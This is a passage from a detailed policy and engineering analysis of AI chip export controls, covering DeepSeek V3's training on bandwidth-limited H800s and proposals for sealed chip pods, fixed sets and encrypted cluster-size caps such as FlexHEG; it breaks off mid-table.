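Most of the remaining traffic moved while the GPUs were calculating. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs the forward pass of one piece of a batch with the backward pass of another, so that one can compute while the other communicates. DualPipe is a form of pipeline parallelism, and it also shortens the idle time that pipelines suffer from. In a conventional pipeline with P stages, the idle time per step is

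(P − 1)(F + B)

where F and B are the times for the forward and backward passes of one piece. DualPipe feeds in work from both ends of the pipeline, which changes the idle time to

(P/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W)

where F&B is the time for a paired forward and backward pass, and W is the part of the backward pass that computes the gradients for the parameters. V3's pipeline had 16 stages, so the first factor fell from 15 to 7. In exchange, each GPU had to store two copies of its share of the parameters. According to Zhao and colleagues' measurements, a training step took 19.9 seconds. Forward and backward passes overlapped for about 14 of those seconds, and the pipeline was idle for 2.1.

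Moving the data also took up processor time. The H800 has 132 processor cores (Nvidia calls them streaming multiprocessors), and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them to pass data between InfiniBand and NVLink and to add up the experts' results. This left the matrix-multiplication circuits in those 20 cores idle. If every core would otherwise have been calculating constantly, the loss would be 15 per cent of the main stage, or about 400,000 GPU-hours, worth $0.8 million at DeepSeek's assumed rent.

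DeepSeek wrote part of this communication code with customised instructions in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's GPUs. According to the technical report, this reduced interference with the cores doing the calculations. The custom code could not restore the NVLink connections that Nvidia had removed.

### What the slower NVLink cost

The slower NVLink probably slowed DeepSeek's traffic between experts very little. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report calculates that NVLink could deliver each token to an average of 3.2 experts per server in the time InfiniBand needed to bring it there. V3 sends each token to eight experts in up to four servers, which is an average of two per server when it uses all four. DeepSeek could have raised the number of experts from eight to 13 without increasing communication time. NVLink therefore had spare capacity even at its reduced speed, and the same InfiniBand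 adapters would still have been the main limit with an H100's faster NVLink.

A later DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), contains a formula that leads to the same conclusion. Communication can disappear entirely behind computation if

C/B ≤ V_comp/V_comm

where C is the chip's computing speed, B is its interconnect bandwidth, and the right-hand side is the number of operations a task requires for each byte it sends. For one token and one expert, the forward pass takes 6hd operations and sends 3h bytes, where h is the number of values that represent a token and d is the width of the expert. The ratio is 2d. V3's experts are 2,048 wide, so each GB/s of bandwidth can hide the communication for about 4.1 trillion operations per second. The H800's NVLink, at the 160 GB/s it achieves, can keep up with 655 trillion, well above the 432 trillion that the chips averaged. InfiniBand at 40 GB/s can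 keep up with only 164 trillion if every expert is in another server. The backward pass is easier, since it involves twice the arithmetic for about the same traffic, but the network was clearly the tighter constraint.

The cut slowed tensor parallelism. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, H800s took about 13 per cent longer than H100s. DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the limited NVLink bandwidth. To fit the model into memory without it, the engineers recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them, and kept a running average of the parameters in the host processor's memory. The technical report describes the extra computation as minor. It also calls tensor parallelism "costly" without mentioning the H800's reduced links, so DeepSeek might have avoided it on H100s too.

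Running the finished model depends on links differently. To generate text, DeepSeek spread V3 over at least 320 GPUs in 40 servers, with one expert on each GPU, and sent the experts' traffic directly over InfiniBand. Zhao and colleagues calculate that InfiniBand would limit this setup to 67 tokens per second for each user, while a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs joined by NVLink at 900 GB/s one way could in theory reach about 1,200. They did not test this, and the calculation ignores most practical delays. But it suggests that response speed depends heavily on the number of GPUs in a high-bandwidth domain, and restoring the H800's full NVLink speed would not have enlarged its eight-GPU domain.

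### Whether the threshold failed

In DeepSeek's own evaluation, V3 was comparable with the leading closed models of its time. If the 600 GB/s threshold was meant to stop Chinese companies from training such models, it failed in this case. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already dropped the threshold on similar grounds in October 2023, fourteen months before the V3 report.

The threshold still arguably imposed a serious burden. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in January 2025 that many of V3's innovations were ways to overcome the H800's limited bandwidth, and that such extreme optimisation made sense only for someone restricted to that chip. Zhao and colleagues partly support this, describing the cut to NVLink as a challenge and several design choices as responses to it.

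But most of those choices would have made sense on H100s. NVLink is 9 times as fast as InfiniBand in an H100 server, compared with 4 times in an H800 server, so DeepSeek would still have had reason to cap the number of servers, overlap communication with computing and assign cores to forwarding data. The H100 also supports 8-bit arithmetic. Only the decision to avoid tensor parallelism depends directly on NVLink's speed, and mixture-of-experts models have less use for tensor parallelism anyway because each expert is small.

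The engineering work may well have cost DeepSeek more than the lost processor time, though there is no public figure for it. But a company has to write such software only once, and the limit weakens as the software spreads. DeepSeek released DeepEP, its library for traffic between experts, as open source, so the next buyer of slowed chips would have had much less work to do.

V3 is much less informative about very large clusters. It was trained on 2,048 GPUs when competitors were already using tens of thousands of chips, and the gradient exchange takes up a larger share of each step as a cluster grows. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report predicts that DualPipe would keep the overhead of expert traffic near zero in larger models, as long as the ratio of computing to communication stayed the same, but a run of this size could not test that.

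DeepSeek had planned for a larger cluster. Its InfiniBand network had eight separate planes, one for each GPU in a server, and with ordinary 64-port switches this layout could connect 16,384 GPUs. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network of that size would cost $72 million, or about $4,400 per GPU. They report that DeepSeek installed just over two thousand GPUs "due to policy and regulatory constraints". They don't name the constraints, but the most likely one is the October 2023 rule, which stopped further sales of the H800. If so, the sales ban limited the cluster's size, while the earlier limit on each chip's links had only made the cluster somewhat less convenient to use.

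Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, defended export controls on similar grounds in January 2025. He argued that V3's cost was in line with the normal fall in training costs, and that DeepSeek had probably received its H800s before the 2023 ban. Amodei has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors, but his timing fits the evidence. V3 discredits a particular limit, not export controls in general.

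V3 relied heavily on its unrestricted network, so it does not show that all connection limits are useless. Each token is represented by 7,168 numbers, which are sent to as many as four servers at one byte per number and returned at two bytes per number. Over 58 layers and both the forward and backward passes, this adds up to about 10 megabytes per token. Each GPU's share of a training step was 30,720 tokens, or about 307 GB of traffic. Moving that much data takes nearly eight seconds at 40 GB/s, which fits easily into a 20-second step, but it would take 77 seconds at a tenth of that speed. DeepSeek would surely have designed a different model for such a slow network, but it could not have trained this one at a similar cost.

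### DeepSeek's models and hardware in 2026

DeepSeek previewed its next generation of models, V4, in April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token, and the smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. DeepSeek removed the cap on how many servers a token may reach in both models, and *DeepSeek-V4* mentions a redesign of the parallelism to keep training efficient. The cap therefore looks like a compromise that DeepSeek gave up when it could.

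DeepSeek's engineers overlapped communication and computing further by dividing the experts into small groups, so that the GPUs can calculate with one group while the data for the next is on its way. On both Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the technique. In the paper, DeepSeek advises chip makers to balance computing speed and bandwidth, because bandwidth beyond that point brings diminishing returns. It was still giving this advice after it had apparently gained access to much faster links.

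DeepSeek has not given an account of V4's hardware like the one it gave for V3. The most detailed evidence comes from *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which Unemployment Labs published in November. Its author, Will DePue, recovered traces of the random numbers used to initialize each model's parameters and searched for the hardware that would produce them. V3 matched Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300. All four are Blackwell chips that need a US licence for export to China. DePue estimates that V4-Pro was trained on 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000.

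The method identifies the chips on which DeepSeek started the models, and inferring that the same chips did the training is reasonable but not certain. It does not establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. According to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Ditches Nvidia, AMD for V4 Launch*, a US official had told Reuters that DeepSeek may have used Blackwell chips inside mainland China. Huawei said that its own chips did part of V4-Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Both accounts could be true, and Quartz noted in April that the division of work between Nvidia and Huawei was unknown. If DePue is right about Blackwell, V4 is not a second example of successful training on slowed links.

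DeepSeek now intends to rely more on Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and expect it to use mainly Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. Their account again points to a shortage of chips as the main obstacle. They also report that in September DeepSeek released an Ascend version of DeepEP, the communication library it had developed for Nvidia's GPUs. In December it published the code it uses to run its newer V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

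Feng (2026) points out in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that running models is easier for Chinese chips than training them. In June the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained V4-Pro on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of V3's GPU-hours, and although newer models use more, the main training stage is a much harder test. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 for that stage of V5 in 2027.

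The links between chips may decide whether DeepSeek's plan to pretrain on Ascend chips succeeds. Huxiu's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 更新强化编程与成本优势，昇腾预训练计划叠加中美政策限制* (2026) identifies the hard part as communication and fault recovery across ten thousand chips, not the performance of a single one. Ten thousand is about five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, and Huxiu does not expect the full results before 2028.

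## The proposal for sealed pods of up to 256 chips

DeepSeek could train V3 on slowed chips because it was free to connect its servers with an ordinary network. The October 2023 rule that ended sales of the H800 also outlined a product that would restrict that network. The product's chips would run and communicate with one another at full speed, but they could exchange very little data with anything outside it.

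### The question in the October 2023 rule

The sketch appears in a list of questions on which the Bureau of Industry and Security invited comments. In Question 2, the Bureau asked for technical solutions that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train large "dual-use" models, which have both civilian and military uses. It suggested that it could exempt products with such a solution from 3A090 and 4A090.

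The Bureau's example was a product containing accelerators, host processors and network adapters, with up to 256 accelerators in one high-bandwidth domain. The product could not exchange more than 1 GB/s with the outside "in at least one of the input or output direction". The Bureau wrote "e.g." before 256, so the figure was only an illustration. It may have come from Nvidia's DGX GH200, which was announced in May 2023 and joined 256 chips by NVLink.

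One GB/s is very little for a pod of this size. The 2022 threshold allowed each chip just under 600 GB/s, counting both directions, but all 256 chips in the pod would share 1 GB/s in the restricted direction. Engineers planning a large cluster today consider much higher speeds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) compares 50 and 100 GB/s per GPU, the one-way speeds of 400- and 800-gigabit network adapters. At 50 GB/s each, 256 GPUs could together send 12,800 GB/s.

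The pod's devices would need a way to distinguish members from outsiders. In the Bureau's example, each device sends the others a cryptographic signature made with a private key, which is held in a tamperproof root of trust in the device's silicon. The Bureau asked for specific designs that would be difficult to circumvent, with estimates of their cost, time to market and likely demand. It did not draft an exemption, so a manufacturer that built such a pod could not be sure it would be allowed to sell it.

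### RAND's "fixed set"

In January 2024, the research organisation RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues that introduced the term "fixed set". Kulp also co-wrote the 2025 paper by O'Gara and colleagues, which explains how a fixed set would work.

The manufacturer assembles the chips into a pod and authorises each one to connect only to the others. Each chip's root of trust protects this arrangement. The chips identify one another by attestation, with a neighbouring chip as the verifier, so no official has to be present or online. The chips also test themselves and their connections for unauthorised changes. If someone modifies a chip's firmware or connects an additional chip to the pod, the affected chips stop working.

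The Bureau's example is milder because it would slow traffic to outsiders without shutting anything down. A shutdown is a stronger deterrent, but a false alarm could then disable equipment worth millions of dollars.

The manufacturer locks the list of chips that belong to the pod. Enclosing the pod in a sealed box is optional. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes enclosures that resist tampering or respond to it. CNAS argues that these need not be perfect, as long as opening one is expensive or risks destroying the chip.

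Some of the necessary hardware already exists. Nvidia's H100 has circuits that encrypt data crossing its PCIe connection. Nvidia added them for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. O'Gara and colleagues note that NVLink would probably need similar circuits. They think later chips may have them anyway, because customers want confidential computing across several GPUs. Without them, the chips could challenge one another at random intervals, which would be less secure.

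Sources disagree about how close this brings a fixed set to being practical. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, argue that governance mechanisms of this general kind are "completely compatible" with leading chips and would not impose serious costs on manufacturers. They wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. CNAS is more cautious, and more convincing on this point, warning that the H100's protections cannot withstand an attacker with physical access to the chip. The owner of a pod always has that access.

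O'Gara and colleagues call hardware mechanisms in general promising but leave open which component should enforce a limit on connections. They doubt that a regulator could rely on data centres' cluster-management software, because it differs between suppliers and may be easy to tamper with. A fixed set of chips seems to avoid part of this problem, because a chip that only has to check its neighbours against a list doesn't need a map of the whole cluster.

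Sastry and colleagues, whose pod works similarly, mention the Bureau's question in a footnote. They see an advantage in building the limit into hardware, because it stays with the chip whoever owns it, including a smuggler. But they leave the right external bandwidth to further research, and they want such mechanisms to accompany conventional enforcement. The Bureau's figure of 1 GB/s is specific enough that its effects can be estimated.

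### Two pods training one model

Suppose two pods of 256 chips use data parallelism to train a model with 400 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 800 GB. For two participants, the ring formula 2(N−1)/N gives 1, so each pod must both send and receive 800 GB in every training step. At 1 GB/s, this takes 800 seconds.

The arithmetic takes much less time. If each pod processes one million tokens per step, and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second (about 40 per cent of an H100's peak), the time is

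(6 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^6) / (256 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 23 seconds.

The two pods together would therefore need about 823 seconds for a step of two million tokens. One pod alone would need 47 seconds, so adding the second pod makes training more than 17 times slower.

This assumes that the pods exchange complete, uncompressed gradients after every step, and that they finish computing before they start. Overlapping the two would save at most 23 seconds. The size of the batch matters much more, because a larger batch gives the pods more arithmetic for each exchange. Let P be the number of parameters, T the number of tokens each pod processes per step, S the pod's speed in operations per second and B the external bandwidth in bytes per second. Two pods are faster than one only if the computing time for one pod's share exceeds the exchange time:

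6PT/S > 2P/B, which simplifies to T > S/(3B).

For these pods, T has to exceed 34 million tokens, or 68 million for the pair, whatever the size of the model, because the number of parameters cancels out.

| Tokens per step, in total | One pod alone | Two pods at 1 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 47 s | 823 s |
| 16 million | 375 s | 988 s |
| 63 million | 1,477 s | 1,538 s |
| 100 million | 2,344 s | 1,972 s |

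DeepSeek trained V3 with batches of about 63 million tokens, so the break-even point is high but plausible. Developers can't keep enlarging the batch to avoid the cap, because beyond some size, extra text improves each update less and less.

A mixture-of-experts model is harder to split this way. Two pods training V3 would have to exchange gradients for all 671 billion parameters, although each token uses only a fraction of them. At V3's batch size, the arithmetic for one training step would take about 77 seconds and the exchange would take 1,342 seconds. One pod alone would finish the step in 154 seconds.

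Pipeline parallelism leaves less margin. If each pod holds half the layers, the pods exchange intermediate results instead of parameter gradients. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of about the right size, represents each token with 16,384 numbers. At two bytes per number, a step of two million tokens sends 66 GB across the boundary in each direction, which takes 66 seconds at 1 GB/s. That is 40 per cent longer than the 47 seconds one pod takes, but sending the numbers in a more compact format could make two pods faster than one. The gain would be small, since the same link would still limit a longer chain of pods. But the 800-second figure makes a 1 GB/s cap look much safer than it is.

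The cap works even if it applies in only one direction, because both methods need traffic both ways. If the hardware limits output, a pod might be able to receive data at 100 GB/s, but another sealed pod can send it data at no more than 1 GB/s. Even if the partner is an ordinary cluster with no limit, the sealed pod needs 800 seconds to send its own gradients. If the hardware limits input instead, the pod can send its gradients quickly but has to wait for everyone else's, or for the updated parameters.

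All these figures hold only if every exit from the pod obeys the cap. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised devices could act as a bridge, carrying averaged gradients between groups of chips. An attacker would therefore not need to defeat the protection on all 256 chips. With a single bridge at the 50 GB/s of an ordinary adapter, the exchange in the first example would take 16 seconds and the whole step 39 seconds, which is faster than one pod alone. The cap also relies on pods having to synchronise at every step, and some training methods synchronise rarely.

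### Repairs, loading and other layouts

Chips break, and the owner of a fixed set cannot simply plug in new ones. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and traced about 59 per cent of them to GPUs. At that rate, a pod of 256 chips would have about 26 GPU problems a year. Many of these would need only a restart, but a pod that could never accept a replacement would gradually lose working chips. O'Gara and colleagues consider this a particular challenge for the fixed set.

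To allow for chip failures, the manufacturer could include spares from the start, but these would have to count towards the 256 unless the hardware kept them switched off until another chip failed. It could also replace the whole pod, which is secure but wasteful. The most practical option is to authorise a repair by signing a new membership list, ideally after receiving proof from the old chip that it is permanently disabled. However, whoever holds the signing key could then admit new members, so the fixed set would become something close to an adjustable cap, and the security of every pod would depend on how the key was used.

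Loading a model into the pod would be quick even if the cap applied to input. The 400-billion-parameter model takes up 800 GB and would load in about 13 minutes. V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would occupy about 59 terabytes at four bytes each and take 16 hours to load, which is negligible in a run lasting months. Video would take much longer to load.

A cap on output alone would remove the loading delay, and most customers would probably prefer it. Generated text needs very little bandwidth. But developers regularly save the state of a training run in case of a crash. Each save is several terabytes and would take more than an hour through the cap, so the pod would need its own storage. The designer would then have to treat any removable storage as another way for data to leave the pod.

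Loading a model becomes very slow under a much tighter cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which adapts the fixed set for use under a treaty, gives 1 megabit per second as an example of a low-bandwidth setting, and the same model would take 74 days to load at that speed. The paper therefore proposes a physical switch that would occasionally give a pod a normal connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the model would load in 16 seconds. But the owner could also send gradients during the fast period, so the limit would depend on somebody checking how the owner used the connection, or on training being impractical with one exchange every two days.

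CNAS suggests that limits on traffic leaving a group of chips could also protect AI companies' models from theft, which might give customers a reason to want them. However, the Bureau's cap is too loose to prevent theft, because a thief could copy the 400-billion-parameter model in the same 13 minutes.

Customers who need more than 256 connected chips have a stronger complaint. DeepSeek's published setup for running V3 used at least 320 GPUs, so it would not fit in one pod, although DeepSeek could have chosen a smaller setup. Scientific simulations can also need fast links between thousands of chips, and the number of connected chips doesn't show whether they are running a climate model or a language model. CNAS expects a bandwidth limit to still allow other high-end computing, but this can only be true of work that fits within the limit. Cloud companies would also lose the freedom to regroup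 their chips as customers come and go.

The Bureau accepted this burden on large training runs because it wanted to permit training "at a small or medium scale". But the limit applies to each pod, and a customer could buy any number of pods. A company with a thousand pods could run a thousand medium-sized experiments at once or serve a finished model to a very large number of users. It could also use most of its pods to generate answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task. The answers are mostly text, and the pods producing them don't exchange gradients. This kind of training was much less important in 2023, and a cap designed around gradient exchange is poorly suited to limiting it.

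### Faster chips in the same pod

Because the limit is on the number of chips, it allows more computing power with every generation. A pod of 256 H800s could have completed the V3 training run in about 15 months at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved. A pod of 256 Rubins, about four times as fast, would need less than four months if developers could use it as efficiently.

The Bureau's example limit would therefore not have prevented a buyer who was willing to wait from training a model as good as V3, and with current chips the wait would not be long. The limit is more effective against large dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Training the 400-billion-parameter model on as much text as V3 was trained on would take one pod 11 years at the speeds assumed above, or nearly three years with Rubins.

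Regulators could respond by limiting the pod's total computing power instead of the number of chips. If the limit were the peak speed of 256 H100s, a pod could contain only 63 Rubin GPUs, fewer than the 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. The manufacturer knows what goes into the pod, so a limit on total computing power is easy to enforce in this case. Chips in a sealed pod do not get faster after the sale, and regulators could lower the permitted number of chips for each new generation.

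Faster chips also make it less worthwhile to join pods. In the formula above, making a pod four times as fast raises the break-even batch from 34 million tokens per pod to about 138 million, because the arithmetic takes less time while the external link stays at 1 GB/s. So with each generation, the limit on chip count allows more computing power per pod, but the external cap makes it harder to combine pods efficiently.

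Better algorithms are a harder problem because they make pods already in customers' hands more useful. CNAS argues that the amount of hardware needed for a given capability falls over time. Partly for this reason, it prefers limits that the exporter can update, which it calls "bandwidth bottlenecking." CNAS treats this as another name for the fixed set, but the two differ. A truly fixed set is simpler and has no update mechanism to attack, while an updatable limit lets officials correct a number they got wrong.

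### What the industry told the Bureau

The Bureau of Industry and Security's comment record (2023) lists 41 comments on the October rule as a whole. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry by revenue, answered question 2 directly. Its answer was one short paragraph in a 21-page submission and offered a "cautionary note".

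The association mainly argued that mechanisms of this kind would discourage foreign customers from buying American chips, because customers would worry about privacy or suspect that the US government could monitor how they used the chips. It argued that this loss would go well beyond the cost of designing the feature. It did not estimate the loss or the design cost, and it did not comment on the 256-chip limit or the 1 GB/s cap.

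The association also doubted that such mechanisms could track semiconductors when the industry ships more than a trillion of them a year, but this objection does not apply to the proposal. Question 2 concerned only advanced AI chips and the computers containing them, which are a tiny fraction of that number. The Bureau's example also did not involve tracking, since a fixed set can enforce its limit without reporting anything.

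The prediction about customers is harder to dismiss, because buyers cannot easily confirm that a chip contains no hidden reporting function. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. If an ordinary chip can attract that suspicion, customers would surely suspect one sold with an American lock on its connections. But a Chinese buyer in 2024 might have preferred a sealed pod of H100s to the much slower H20, the legal alternative. The association offered no evidence either way.

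Chaudhry and Klein were much more enthusiastic and recommended a pilot programme. Unlike the Bureau's example, their suggestion would require a chip in a cluster above a certain size or connection speed to get remote approval to continue operating. They also described a working demonstration by the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, a start-up. It showed that one company could run a model on another's machine while keeping the model secret and retaining an off switch. The demonstration ran on Intel processors and did not test a limit on connections, so it is weak evidence that a sealed pod would work.

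### Whether anyone has adopted it

No government appears to have adopted the exemption, and no vendor appears to sell a sealed pod of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) revised the October rule in April 2024, but described its changes as corrections and clarifications. CNAS notes that in July 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill with a section directing the Commerce Department to report on the feasibility of using on-chip mechanisms for export control.

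The idea persists mainly in policy proposals. CNAS wants officials to offer better licensing terms for chips with approved security features, starting with location verification and possibly adding bandwidth limits later. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists the sale of chips in fixed sets among possible export conditions, but warns that some of the mechanisms it discusses may take years of research to implement securely. Location checks are easier and have drawn more interest from Congress, where Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives export certificates, periodic location checks and software-based authentication as examples, none of which would limit how many chips a buyer could connect.

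US policy has since moved away from the arrangement in question 2, which offered full-speed chips in exchange for restricted connections. The January 2026 terms allow case-by-case licences for H200s without requiring sealed pods, although the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 as well suited to large-scale training.

Nvidia had little reason to develop a pod while the exemption remained hypothetical. It could sell the H20 instead, without new security hardware or a promise to repair customers' pods. The hardware mechanisms in policy proposals also "remain largely unexamined from an engineering perspective", according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, more than two years after the Bureau asked for designs, costs and a timetable.

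## Caps enforced by authenticated and encrypted links

A fixed set of chips can change once somebody can authorise a replacement for a broken one. An adjustable cap allows changes from the start. The owner can connect governed chips freely up to a limit, which an authorised body can raise or lower after the sale. A regulator could then let an approved developer build a larger cluster without new hardware. But the manufacturer no longer decides in advance which chips belong together, so the chips themselves have to identify which others are in their cluster.

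### Counting peers

O'Gara and colleagues outline how this would work. Each chip has a secret key that proves its identity, and two chips verify each other's identity with public-key cryptography before they exchange data. Each chip also has a cap on the number of chips it may communicate with, and it refuses further connections once it reaches that number. It accepts a new cap only if a trusted body, such as a regulator, has authorised it, in practice with a valid digital signature. The chip checks the cap periodically, and if the cap has fallen, it restricts or shuts down communication with other chips. A chip that detects tampering stops working, as in a fixed set.

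A cap on the number of peers each chip can communicate with does not by itself limit the size of a cluster. A chip can take part in a very large training run with only a few peers. In a ring all-reduce, for example, every chip exchanges data with just two neighbours, however many chips are in the ring. The cap therefore has to apply to the whole group.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule for limiting cluster size. Before chips form a cluster, they check that they all have the same list of its members. If two chips can connect only when their lists are identical, every chip in a ring must have the same list, and that list must include the whole ring. The chips also check that their total computing power is below a threshold. Traffic to anything outside the cluster is limited to a very low bandwidth.

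The threshold is set in computing power, so it does not loosen as chips get faster. Each chip can calculate the total by adding up the known speeds of the chip models on the list, without having to measure it.

Lowering a cap is harder than raising it, because a chip's owner will deliver a message that raises the cap but can block one that lowers it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, make this point about remote off switches and conclude that only a permission that expires is reliable. A chip would keep its higher cap until its licence expired, then return to a lower one. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a reduction for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce the delay but make more work for the owner. The chip also needs a trustworthy clock and a record of the latest licence version it has accepted, or the owner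 could reuse an old licence.

### Keys for two groups of eight

The owner controls the switches and cables, and so could redirect data after the identity check at the start of a connection. If a chip encrypts everything it sends and only permitted peers have the key, no one else can read the redirected data.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out a protocol for forming encrypted clusters. Suppose 16 chips share one switch and the limit is eight chips per group. In slightly condensed form, the protocol would work like this:

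1. The owner declares which chips will communicate: chips 1 to 8 in one group and chips 9 to 16 in the other.
2. Each chip asks an outside authority for permission to send data to the seven others in its group. The authority returns a signed approval and the seven chips' public keys.
3. Each chip generates a random session key for its outgoing data. It encrypts seven copies of this key, one with each peer's public key, and sends them out.
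4. The peers decrypt their copies, can check the approval for themselves, and load the session key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

Each chip now has eight session keys, its own and seven from its peers. Sixteen chips make 240 pairs of sender and receiver. The chips have exchanged keys for the 112 pairs within the groups, but not for the 128 pairs that cross between them.

If the switch delivers chip 3's data to chip 12, chip 12 cannot read it. The encryption method, AES-GCM, also attaches a tag that nobody can produce without the session key, so chip 12 will detect that the data did not come from its own group. The switch can lose or delay data, and its owner can see how much is moving, but it cannot merge the groups, so it does not need to be attested. Whoever issues the keys sets the maximum group size, because putting all 16 chips in one group would require each chip to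 have keys from 15 others, and the authority would refuse to approve that.

This works only if the chip encrypts or restricts every route out, including PCIe. Otherwise data could pass through the host processor to another group. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to PCIe connections as a further deterrent. Some data, such as a model's answers to users, has to leave unencrypted, so the chips still need a tight bandwidth limit on that traffic.

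Encryption makes it much easier to save data from a training run outside a sealed pod. The 2024 proposal by Petrie and colleagues would let data leave at full speed if it were encrypted so that only the same cluster could decrypt it. At 50 GB/s, a developer could save five terabytes to ordinary outside storage in under two minutes, compared with well over an hour under a 1 GB/s cap.

The same proposal suggests applying the limit on outside traffic to an average over several days, so that owners can load data quickly at the start of a job. An average of 1 GB/s allows 259 terabytes over three days, which is more than enough for V3's training text, and that text would load in 20 minutes at 50 GB/s. But averaging also loosens the limit on training. In the previous section's example, two pods needed 800 seconds to exchange gradients at 1 GB/s. Under an averaged limit, they could do it in 16 seconds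 at 50 GB/s and compute for the rest of the 800 seconds. This would halve the batch size at which two pods become faster than one, from 34 million tokens per pod to 17 million.

Encryption is a problem for switches that add up gradients in transit, because they have to read the gradients to add them. Petrie and Aarne would make these switches trusted members of the group, with their own keys and protections. The owner would have to buy compliant switches or give up adding gradients in transit.

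### The cost of encrypting everything

Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES-GCM takes about 75 simple operations per byte. Encrypting and decrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic, 900 GB/s counting both directions, would therefore take

(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4 per cent

of the chip's 8-bit computing speed. This is a rough estimate, and a manufacturer would probably use dedicated circuits instead. PCIe traffic would take only about 0.5 per cent.

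If even that overhead is too high, the chips could authenticate a random sample of the data. Every block would carry what looks like a valid tag, but only some tags would be real, and the receiver would check a fraction of those. If the receiver ends up checking one block in a hundred, the chance that 1,000 forged blocks all escape detection is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. Exchanging a large model's gradients would involve far more than 1,000 blocks.

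The drawback is that chips outside the group can now read the data. The limit then depends entirely on receivers rejecting data from non-members, and Petrie and Aarne warn that the security of such a system is much harder to reason about.

### The FlexHEG design

The cluster-size rule and the encryption protocol are both part of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) proposal. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) developed the original concept, and ARIA commissioned the 2025 reports.

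A FlexHEG device holds an AI chip and a much smaller guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor checks whether the chip complies with the rules. In the version that offers the most control over links, a component called the interlock sits on the only path by which data and instructions can enter the AI chip. The guarantee processor controls the exchange of keys through the interlock, which determines which other devices can read the chip's output. It can also block traffic altogether.

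The guarantee processor is separate mainly so that others can trust it. Rival governments probably couldn't inspect all of an Nvidia GPU, but they could examine a small processor with a published design. The interlock also treats the AI chip as a black box, which makes it easier to adapt to other manufacturers' chips. But because the guarantee processor is separate, someone could divert AI chips from the supply chain before it is added, unless each chip is built so that it can't run without the processor.

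FlexHEG could enforce more ambitious rules, such as a limit on the total computation used to train a model. The cluster-size cap is one of the simplest rules, and the reports suggest it as a permanent fallback. If a government stopped renewing a company's licences, the company's chips would still work in small clusters. This would protect owners from an overbearing regulator, but nobody could force them to install a fix for a security flaw in the fallback rule.

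FlexHEG's control of links is still mostly a design. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power use, so it provides little evidence about whether an interlock could handle the chip's traffic.

### Where to enforce the cap

Enforcing a limit on cluster size requires information that most devices do not have. Suppose the 16 chips were connected without encryption to two switches, eight chips to each. If someone joined the switches with a cable, each chip's network adapter would still detect only its own switch. Only the switches would detect a new neighbour, and that alone would not show how many chips were behind it.

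Cluster-management software can show the whole layout, but the owner runs it. If an authority issues the keys, it receives every request to communicate, so it has a complete list of permitted connections without any device surveying the network. Petrie and Aarne also describe a decentralised version, in which each chip looks up public keys in a local table. This is better for privacy, but no authority sees the list of connections, and the limit depends on each chip checking its table correctly.

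| Enforcement point | Connections it can limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Management software | potentially the whole cluster | the owner may be able to alter it |
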